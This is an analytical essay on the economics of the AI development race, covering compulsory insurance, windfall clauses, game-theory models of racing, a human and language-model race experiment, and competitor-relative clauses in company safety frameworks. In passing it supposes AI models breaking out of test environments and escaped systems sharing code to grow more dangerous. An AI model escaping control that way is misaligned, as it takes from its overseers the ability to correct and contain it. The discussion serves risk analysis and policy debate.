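Compulsory insurance could make a developer count losses beyond its own assets. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing 500,000 deaths, a loss of $5 trillion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, but the shareholders' part of it is at most $1.3 billion. An insurer covering the whole loss would need to charge at least $5 billion a year. If the insurer charged less for safer practices, the company would have a reason to count the full loss. If the insurer could not tell careful companies from careless ones and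 charged them all the same, precautions would not lower the company's premium, and the company would have less reason to be careful than before it was insured.

Insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research in some industries, but in others they have charged too little to win customers or encouraged companies to tick boxes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring only the few largest AI developers to insure, and only against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the developers would own a single specialised insurer that provides the cover, so each would partly pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to watch their behaviour. The paper's author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

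Insurance is the only one of these remedies that replaces a developer's estimate of the risk with someone else's, so it best suits an overconfident developer. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes to set a price from, and $5 trillion is probably more than any of them could pay, so the state would have to back the policy. An insurer also has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay a claim.

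Sharing the prize reduces the reward for coming first without changing the loss each firm counts, so fear of disaster has more influence on the firm's decision. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which every firm promises before the race to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. In the example where the leader's advantage produced a 50 percent risk, suppose each firm values a donated dollar half as much as a dollar it keeps. If all the firms promise half the prize, the risk falls to 25 percent. If they promise two thirds, the leader takes full precautions.

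*Strategic Preemption* requires more generous sharing. With the numbers from the deposit example, the loser must receive about 48 percent of the prize for the players to wait as long as they should. The models differ because a careless leader in Bova and colleagues' model lowers its own chance of enjoying the prize, so it already has some reason to take care. In *Strategic Preemption*, the loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect who deploys first, so only a nearly equal split stops the players from rushing.

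Firms can sign a windfall clause on condition that everyone else does, and Bova and colleagues find that they gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. Sharing the winnings also restrains firms that are optimistic about safety, because it reduces what they can win however safe they think they are. But the clause doesn't make anyone count the deaths of strangers, and it gives investors less reason to fund useful AI. A firm rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to disrupt a lawsuit over it, so its rivals may doubt the promise from the start and race anyway.

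## When racing pays for the single developer

A developer that speeds up improves its chance of winning the prize, but it also makes it more likely that a catastrophe will leave it with nothing. Suppose it keeps a stake B if there is no catastrophe, and also wins a prize Π with probability w. If total risk is P, its expected payoff is

(1 − P)(B + wΠ).

A speed-up that raises its chance of winning by Δw and total risk by ΔP pays for the developer when

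(1 − P) × Δw × Π > ΔP × (B + (w + Δw)Π).

The left side is the developer's gain in expected prize, accounting for its chance of surviving to collect it. The right side is the added risk of catastrophe times everything the developer would lose in one, including its improved chance of the prize.

### One speed-up, three stakes

Suppose three equal firms each have a one-in-three chance of winning, total catastrophe risk is 10 percent, and one firm can raise its chance of winning by five percentage points by speeding up. If losers get nothing, that firm gains from speeding up as long as doing so adds less than 11.7 points of risk. Its chance of winning grows by 15 percent, from 33.3 to 38.3 percent, so its chance of surviving can fall from 90 to 78.3 percent before it is worse off. The size of the prize doesn't change this limit, because a catastrophe would destroy the whole prize.

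If the loser gets half as much as the winner, the limit falls to 3.3 points, because the firm gains less by winning and has more to lose. If the person deciding values his own survival at nine times the prize, his limit is 0.5 points.

| What the decision-maker gets without a catastrophe | Most added risk accepted if total risk is 10% | Most added risk accepted if total risk is 75% |
|---|---|---|
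| The prize, or nothing | 11.7 points | 3.3 points |
| The prize, or half as much for losing | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Survival worth nine prizes, and perhaps the prize | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |

The limits are lower at a starting risk of 75 percent because there is less chance of safety left to give up. Expressed as additions to cumulative hazard, the limits are 0.14, 0.037 and 0.005 at any starting risk. So a firm that thinks its rivals have already made the world dangerous has no more reason to add hazard of its own than a firm that thinks the world is safe, if the stake and the prize are the same.

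Whether a speed-up stays within these limits depends on how much hazard it adds. In Gan's contest, a lab needs a head start of almost three months to raise its chance of winning by five percentage points. In his scenario with an assumed total risk of 75 percent, one lab arriving that much earlier adds about 0.08 to cumulative hazard. A firm that gets nothing for losing would accept that, but a firm that gets half the prize would not. In the 25 percent scenario, the same head start adds only about 0.016. If it still raised the chance of winning by five points, both firms would take it. The person who values survival at nine times the prize would refuse in either scenario.

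The condition takes the rivals' speed as given, so it can hold for every firm at once. Suppose the winner gets 100 units, each loser gets 50, and each of three firms can raise its chance of winning by five percentage points by adding three points of risk. Speeding up is then just barely worthwhile, so all three do it. Their chances of winning return to one in three, while total risk rises from 10 to almost 19 percent and each firm's expected payoff falls from 60 to 54 units. In a contest like Gan's, no firm would then gain by slowing down alone.

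### The hurdle for one more month

Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. He calls this amount the hurdle and computes it for three labs in his 75 percent scenario.

Under a common rule, the industry should keep delaying as long as each extra month cuts cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percent. All the labs arrive later together, so one of them still wins the prize, and the industry loses only a month's discounting at 3 percent a year.

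Now suppose each lab chooses its own speed, but a lottery awards the prize, so speed does not help anyone win. A lab still loses 0.25 percent for each month of delay. But when it delays alone, only its own third of the hazard falls, so it gets a third of the safety benefit of a common delay. It therefore delays another month only if a common delay of that month would bring the industry a safety benefit of at least 0.75 percent. The difference between 0.25 and 0.75 is the hazard externality.

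If speed does help, delay also costs the lab some of its chance of winning. Arriving a month earlier raises that chance by about 1.7 points. At Gan's values, where the prize is three times the stake, this is worth 2.5 percent of everything the lab expects to receive. Adding the 0.25 percent for discounting gives 2.75 percent, and multiplying by three gives a hurdle of 8.3 percent. In general, a lab accepts another month if

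V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where V is the value of a month, N the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly the contest rewards arriving early, and π the prize's share of what all the labs together stand to receive.

| What the labs take into account | Hurdle, a month | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
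| Separate choices, prize by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Contest, and each lab counts a third | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Gan assumes that racing labs use half their compute for research, as in the AI Futures Project's example, and then works out how strong the contest must be to make that their best choice. The 8.3 percent figure is therefore not evidence that the contest is this strong. If the contest were half as strong, the labs would use 8 percent of their compute for research, and total risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, they would use 95 percent, which is all the compute not reserved for safety, and total risk would be 81 percent.

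A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6 in the weaker contest and about 6 in the stronger one. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The lead in capabilities has passed from one lab to another every few weeks since 2024, which suggests a short lead does little today to decide who wins. A lead at the end of a takeoff could be much harder to reverse.

Gan's method also fails for some inputs. If a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, or carried a risk below about 12 percent, no strength of contest would make half of compute the labs' best choice. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend half would do better by either slowing almost to a stop or racing at full speed. Labs can still gain from racing in short takeoffs, and they race even faster if Gan keeps the original strength of the contest instead of refitting it.

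### Contest and externality

Gan also separates the danger caused by the contest from the danger caused by the hazard externality. Total risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of that gap. If each lab first counts all the hazard it adds, risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

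The order matters because the two causes multiply. The contest is worth only 2.5 percent a month to a lab, but it accounts for 7.5 points of the hurdle because the lab counts only a third of the hazard. Liability, or any other remedy that made labs count more of the hazard, would therefore also reduce the contest's effect.

At an assumed risk of 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 69 percent if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted last, for an average of 44 percent. The hurdle at that risk is only 1.7 percent a month, and discounting and the externality already account for 0.75 of it. So even within one model, it is unclear whether the rush for first place or the neglect of other labs' losses is the larger problem.

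Lower risk can also make speed more attractive. Suppose the labs learned 25 percent more from safety research each month. If they kept their speed, total risk in the 75 percent scenario would fall to 63 percent. But each month of speed would then reduce safety by less, so the labs would speed up by raising research from 50 to 61 percent of compute. The risk would end up at 66 percent, losing about a quarter of the improvement.

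### When the catastrophe drops out of the choice

In Gan's model, a higher risk makes a lab more careful because the lab's own speed changes the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players who each decide whether to deploy a powerful system first or let the other do so, and a higher risk does not make them more careful.

This example applies the paper's formulas to the numbers used earlier for deposits: development costs 10 units, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000. The technology is worth 50 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. Deploying first has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = −65, while letting the rival deploy has an expected payoff of −100. Both are worse than the zero each would get if nobody deployed, but deploying first loses less than letting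 the rival deploy, so the player deploys.

If the catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 units instead, deploying first would give −965 and waiting would give −1,000. The difference would still be 35 units because both payoffs include the same expected loss from a catastrophe.

Each player therefore still deploys once the technology is worth about 11 units. A player without a rival would wait until it was worth 122, when the prize covers the player's own expected loss. The paper calls the range between 11 and 122 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With a catastrophe of 10,000 units, the region would extend to 1,122.

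The result depends on the assumption that a catastrophe is equally likely whether the player or its rival deploys. This implies that the rival certainly deploys if the player waits, and that the rival's system is no safer than the player's, even if it arrives later.

Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back. With a loss of 1,000, deploying first is better only if the rival has more than a 65 percent chance of deploying when the player waits. With a loss of 10,000, that chance must exceed 96.5 percent. Or suppose the rival certainly deploys, but with a safer system, perhaps because it has had more time to test. An improvement of 3.5 points in the chance of safety then makes waiting better if the loss is 1,000, and about a third of a point is enough if the loss is 10,000. So if the player's choice changes the odds of a catastrophe even slightly, a bigger catastrophe is a stronger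 reason to wait.

The paper compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a country that doesn't strike first stays at peace, so the prospect of a more destructive war deters a first strike. The AI race would resemble the standoff if holding back persuaded the rival to do the same.

The paper makes a similar point about monitoring. If a player could verify that its rival was far from being able to deploy, it could ignore the rival and weigh the catastrophe normally. But near the end of the race, monitoring could lead a player that saw it was about to lose to deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win.

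The paper also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This prediction is too strong if a developer learned something about its own system from the accident. A company whose models had just broken out of a test environment might reasonably think itself more dangerous than its rivals, and would then have a reason to wait.

### When danger stops the race

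Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, since a high enough hazard rules out constant racing in their September 2026 model.

The cutoffs between racing and pacing depend on how profits respond to capability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm's profits rise 3 percent for each month of its own progress and fall 1.5 percent for each month of its rival's. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm, and that the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety knowledge.

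If both firms race, their profits grow by 1.5 percent a month. If both keep pace with safety knowledge instead, profits grow half as fast and the danger disappears. Racing therefore adds 0.75 percentage points to monthly growth, which is worth the danger to the firms if the hazard is below 0.75 percent a month. In that case, neither firm would agree to pace forever, because a firm that races can secure at least the payoff it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does.

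The other cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows down. If the firm slows to the pace of safety knowledge, it loses 1.5 percent a month of its own profit growth but removes the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 1.5 percent a month, even this temporary safety is worth more than the lost growth, so a leader would do better by slowing down and always racing is not an equilibrium.

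Between 0.75 and 1.5 percent a month, each firm's best choice depends on what the other does. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. If the rival instead starts pacing too once it catches up, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety.

Estimates of the hazard differ by more than the gap between these cutoffs. Paul Christiano's September figures imply 0.34 to 0.5 percent a month, which would leave racing as the only outcome. Gan's 75 percent scenario averages almost 8 percent a month over the takeoff, far too high for racing to last. If profits rose and fell three times as fast with capability, both cutoffs would be three times as high.

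Faster safety research makes racing less attractive in this model but more attractive in Gan's. If safety knowledge advanced 80 percent as fast as a racing firm, the cutoffs would fall to 0.3 and 0.6 percent a month. Firms that keep pace with safety could then grow almost as fast as firms that race, so they would give up little by not racing. Gan's labs have no safety threshold to follow, and better safety research makes fast research less dangerous for them.

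Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model becomes visible to rivals, and starts to earn money and cause danger, only some time after a firm builds it. During that delay, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead. In the example, with profits discounted at 2 percent a month, pacing survives a delay of up to about five months if the hazard is 0.8 percent, and up to about 30 months if it is 1 percent. Companies have kept models unreleased for months, so the difference matters.

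The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what a firm can achieve by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the danger at once, because its system sets the frontier, and its rival may slow down too. In *Strategic Preemption*, holding back doesn't change the danger, because an equally unsafe rival deploys instead. Deployment is also final in that model, and the loser of the race has nothing left to protect, whereas both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits that a disaster would end.

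Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better when one company has a visible lead and its rivals would notice a slowdown. *Strategic Preemption* fits better when companies are level, can't see one another's unreleased systems, and expect the winner to take everything. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level in November 2026, so neither could have slowed progress at the frontier alone.

### The first racer and the second

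People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but it becomes a stag hunt once the danger is high enough. Suppose two developers can each build a powerful system or hold off. Whoever gets there first wins the prize or, with probability p, causes a catastrophe for both. If the rival holds off, building is worth it when the expected prize exceeds the expected loss from doom, D:

(1 − p) × Π > p × D.

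This is the condition from the start of the section, with the whole prize at stake. It holds as long as

p < Π/(Π + D).

The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as the prize is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a developer whose rival holds off can't lose.

If the rival builds, the catastrophe has probability p whether or not the developer builds too, since only the first system counts. The first racer adds all the risk. A second racer gets a chance at the prize with no extra danger, so it joins however high p is.

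The table gives the expected payoffs when winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9.

| Who builds | Developer's payoff if p is 5% | Developer's payoff if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the developer | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only its rival | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5 percent risk, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a developer does best by doing the same as its rival, whether that is building or holding off, so the game is a stag hunt. If losing were less bad than winning is good, both developers would rather race than have neither build when the risk is very low. With a loss of only 0.5 for coming second, this would be true up to a risk of about 2.7 percent.

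A model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, has the same two games but a different threshold. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each chooses between a normal and an accelerated pace, and both pay a fixed expected cost c if either accelerates. The first to arrive gets A, the other gets B, and a country that keeps the normal pace against an accelerating rival has a chance x of arriving first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

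(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger.

Suppose that arriving first is worth 100 and second 40, and that a country has a 30 percent chance of winning if only its rival accelerates. Accelerating too raises that chance by 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.2 × 60, or 12 units. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 900 units, an added risk of 1.3 percent turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, compared with 10 percent in the simpler model with a prize of 100. The threshold is lower because a country that holds back gives up only part of its chance of winning. This model is closer to the decision of a company whose rivals will keep building anyway.

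Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the normal pace brings good returns in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption* responds that their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, and that once a race is under way, each side has to assume the other will accelerate.

In both the simple model and RAND's, one racer is enough to cause the full risk. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, and the stag hunt depends on it. Suppose instead that each racer separately adds the same expected loss, and that accelerating gains 12 units whatever the rival does. If each racer adds 15 units of loss, holding back is best even against a rival that accelerates, so nobody races. If each adds 10, accelerating is always best, and both countries end up 20 units worse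 off than if neither had accelerated. No loss between these two makes it best for each side to copy the other.

When every developer adds its own danger, a developer can decide whether to race by comparing its own gain with the risk it adds, without predicting what its rivals will do. When a second racer adds no danger, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the developer believes someone else is already racing. In *Strategic Preemption*, each player reasons as though it were the second racer, so it always counts its own share of the danger as zero.

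### People and language models in a race game

There is little direct evidence on how people behave when speed brings both rewards and danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple development race. In each round, a player chose a safe move that advanced them one step or an unsafe move that advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

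Unsafe moves raised a player's chance of a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who made only unsafe moves, and half that for a player who made them half the time. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer the setback, so losing players faced no penalty for the risks they had taken. One player's setback never harmed the other, so the experiment tests how people respond to a rival and to their own danger, but not how they would weigh a catastrophe that everyone shares.

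*Humans Are More Diverse* uses the same game and lists its payoffs, including a prize of 100 for finishing ahead. One can use these to calculate a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length, if each player makes the same kind of move in every round.

| Player's moves, and the rival's | Earnings if maximum risk is 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
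| Unsafe, against safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe, against unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe, against unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe moves earn more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 or 90 percent, the best reply is to match the rival's strategy, safe or unsafe, as in a stag hunt. This pattern holds only for players who never vary their moves. Against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the race. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and would earn about 99 units on average.

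Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured separately, also didn't predict how often they played unsafe. The higher risk may have had little effect partly because a single unsafe move earns almost as much at 90 percent (99 units) as at 60 percent (about 103).

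Players responded much more to each other. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions, players were much more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. For a player who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but the evidence is weaker because, in the researchers' fullest analysis, the effect is statistically significant only when they account for each player's opening move. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should check them.

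Copying the rival's last move makes sense in a stag hunt, so the behaviour roughly fits the calculation above. *Humans Are More Diverse* also compares it with a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When payoffs strongly affect which strategies spread, the model predicts unsafe play 98 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent, but only 2 percent at 90 percent. People's behaviour did not change this sharply. The version of the model that fits them best has a lot of random behaviour, and payoffs barely affect which strategies spread. This suggests that a developer's rivals may follow a speed-up even when the danger should deter them.

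Language models varied widely around the human average in how often they played unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that people did so 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini models. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was which player was ahead.

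These percentages are weak evidence of how AI systems would behave in a real race, because a model can choose a legal move without understanding the game. The researchers tested this in detail on a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected earnings 17 percent of the time.

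Small changes to the instructions also affected the results. When the researchers showed the model the immediate consequences of each move, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 percent. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it played unsafe 6 percent of the time if its instructions described a cautious executive and 63 percent if they described a bold one.

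## The argument that rivals would build it anyway

Developers who call AI dangerous and keep building it often point to their rivals. The argument has four steps:

1. Rivals will reach the same capability at about the same time, whatever one firm does.
2. One firm's restraint therefore removes very little risk.
3. Nobody has to bear a large cost to remove very little risk.
4. So the firm may carry on.

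In a stronger version of the argument, having a careful firm at the front makes everyone safer, so stopping would do harm. If that is right, moving fast is desirable, rather than merely excusable as in the first version.

### How much one firm's restraint removes

Rivals have typically matched OpenAI's records within about three and a half months. But in Gan's scenario with an assumed 75 percent risk, holding the frontier back even that long lowers total risk by 8.4 percentage points if all the danger comes from the most advanced system. A firm that is level with a rival can't hold the frontier back at all.

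The argument is also self-reinforcing, since each firm expects its rivals to carry on partly because they make the same argument. In the race among three developers who each have an 80 percent chance of reaching AI capable of killing everyone, total risk falls by 2.9 percentage points if one developer stops and by 17.3 points, six times as much, if two stop together.

The cut in risk is 2.9 points if one developer's stopping persuades neither of the other two to stop. If there were even a one in ten chance that both would stop, the expected cut would be 11.5 points, four times as large.

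Even a small cut in risk may be worth a lot. Calling one firm's added risk "very little" compares it with the total, but the firm has to compare it with the cost of restraint. At Jones's value of $34 trillion per percentage point of extinction risk for Americans, a cut of 2.9 points is worth about three years of US output, and a cut of a hundredth of a point is worth $340 billion, more than a quarter of Anthropic's market value. A decision-maker therefore can't conclude from a firm's small share of the risk that restraint isn't worth the cost, unless the added risk is close to zero or the decision-maker ignores most of the people at risk.

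### The clauses in company frameworks

Several companies have written a version of the argument into their safety rules. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed published safety frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Of the 13 organisations with a framework in October 2025, at least six referred, openly or by implication, to what competitors' models already make possible.

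Companies often measure marginal risk, the extra risk of a model compared with some baseline, such as a world without AI or the models of 2023. Competitor-relative marginal risk uses a world that already contains rivals' models as the baseline. The table gives the clauses as they stood in October 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.

| Company | Version | Rule on other models |
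|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if public models are about as capable and less secure |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model |
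| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looks for material help beyond public research and existing tools |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to back up that claim.

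Meta's rule has a gap when two companies have equally capable models. If either model would be enough for the same attack, neither is essential to it, so neither counts as critical under a literal reading. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

Other industries rarely judge their safety against their worst competitor. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biologists sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a common virus adds little risk, but they work under strict oversight that AI developers don't have.

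### What a company would have to know

To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise total risk by much.

It is hard for a developer to establish even its own model's capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, it may have only published test results and press releases, which can exaggerate what the model can do.

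Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret, and an outsider who queries a model may never see the protections its developer applied before release. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, let alone another company's, and that competitive pressure may bias the comparison.

Errors in judging a rival's safeguards could build up even under OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the rival. Suppose, as an invented example, that two firms follow the rule. Each aims to be 5 percent safer than the other but underestimates the other's safeguards by 20 percent. Each adjustment then leaves the adjusting firm with 0.8 × 1.05, or 84 percent, of the other's actual safeguards. After four adjustments, two by each firm, the last firm to adjust has about half the safeguards it began with, and each firm still believes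 it is the more careful one.

Whether total risk rises depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, the argument holds only if everyone a company turns away knows about a rival's model that gives the same help and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, 60 of them already use a careless rival's model, and the other 40 prefer the careful firm's. If half of the 40 switch when the firm refuses them, 80 people get help. If the firm drops its safeguards, all 100 do, which is 25 percent more.

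Even then, an attacker may gain from having both. One model may be good at planning and another at writing code, so two unguarded models together can enable something that neither could alone.

The number of accidents grows with the number of users. Williams and colleagues give the examples of models worsening a user's mental health or offering bad medical advice. If a careless rival has 100 million users and harms one in a million, it harms 100 people. If a firm with 300 million users lowers its safety to the same standard, it harms another 300 people whom the rival would not have harmed.

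If the risk of losing control of one model is small, adding a second nearly doubles the total risk unless the two share a flaw. Escaped systems might also exchange code and make each other more dangerous.

Small increases also add up, since each company can approve its own. A company that limits each step to 0.1 points can still add a full point in ten steps. If ten companies do this, they add ten points without any of them breaking its own limit. Williams and colleagues warn that such a slow rise might go unnoticed, and that a single company abandoning its safeguards could also set off a sudden drop in safeguards everywhere.

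### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, though a clause about rivals allowed an exception. The company dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy (2026), which took effect on February 24.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the overall risk depends on many developers, so if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

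The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and no competitor is close to one. The second is when every competitor near that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

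The argument about rivals is weakest in those two situations, because either nobody would replace Anthropic or the replacements would be careful. But a close race rules out the first situation, and a single careless competitor rules out the second.

The bar for "highly capable" is also high. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, a model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Progress at double the normal rate also meets it, if automated research is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, which comes close to meeting the second test but does not establish the cause.

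If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must publish how it compares itself with them, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's public mission, must both approve. The company can still use this excuse if it follows these rules.

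Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the change also moved the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if other developers had none. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. This matters a great deal because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

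Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doubts that sufficient regulation is coming and argues that the highest security standards are out of reach for now, as Williams and Freund report. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone in today's political climate, it would look alarmist and its rivals would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. He thinks a call for a joint slowdown carries more weight from a company that could still win.

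Critics reply that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and that some people had relied on it. A company is also less convincing when it asks for limits that it doesn't keep to itself. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and skip the new reports that Anthropic offers in exchange. They think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. On balance they came to accept the change, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. That is a reasonable judgment about honesty, but it doesn't show that a pause by one company would be useless.

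Anthropic then slowed down alone. On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He described the six-week delay as proactive and not prompted by any particular danger. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses newly trained AI to research future models.

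If all six weeks carried over into the takeoff, total risk in Gan's calibration with three equal labs would fall by about 1 percentage point from his assumed 75 percent, or 0.6 points from his assumed 25 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic will make up some of the time.

### The careful firm at the front

The stronger argument resembles a famous 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. George would do good by taking the job because he would slow the weapons programme. An AI company that joins the race and keeps up with the fastest does not slow the work, so any good it does must come some other way.

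Anthropic points to the benefits of its safety research, influence and better practices. A break-even calculation shows how large these benefits would have to be. Suppose three labs each contribute a fixed third of the hazard in Gan's 75 percent scenario. If one leaves, its third disappears, so total risk rises only if losing its research and example increases the hazard from each remaining lab by more than half. If the careful lab contributes half as much hazard as each of its rivals, the threshold falls to a quarter. And if the risk depends only on the most advanced system, and the careful lab's work doesn't push that system forward, any help it gives with safety is a net gain.

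A short pause would not end that help. Anthropic is using its six extra weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment. A pause of a year or more might leave its researchers studying outdated models, so the claim about lost safety research is more plausible for a long pause.

The careful firm's speed also affects its rivals. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the improvement in safety doesn't make up for the added racing. He also notes that a company can set an example without being in the lead. Amodei's story about recruits telling rival companies why they turned them down supports this, since recruits can do that whether or not Anthropic is ahead.

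A cautious firm can also become less careful, and if it cuts its testing to stay ahead, it loses the advantage that made its presence useful. Amodei himself writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, and on whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

### Two careless laboratories

A critic of marginal-risk reasoning compares AI companies with laboratories that experiment on dangerous viruses. Suppose a badly run laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Nobody would think its director's conduct is acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless.

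The case is persuasive, but the director is already wrong about the marginal risk, which is large. One such laboratory has an 11.4 percent chance of starting a pandemic within a year. With two, the chance of at least one pandemic is 21.4 percent, so the second laboratory adds ten points.

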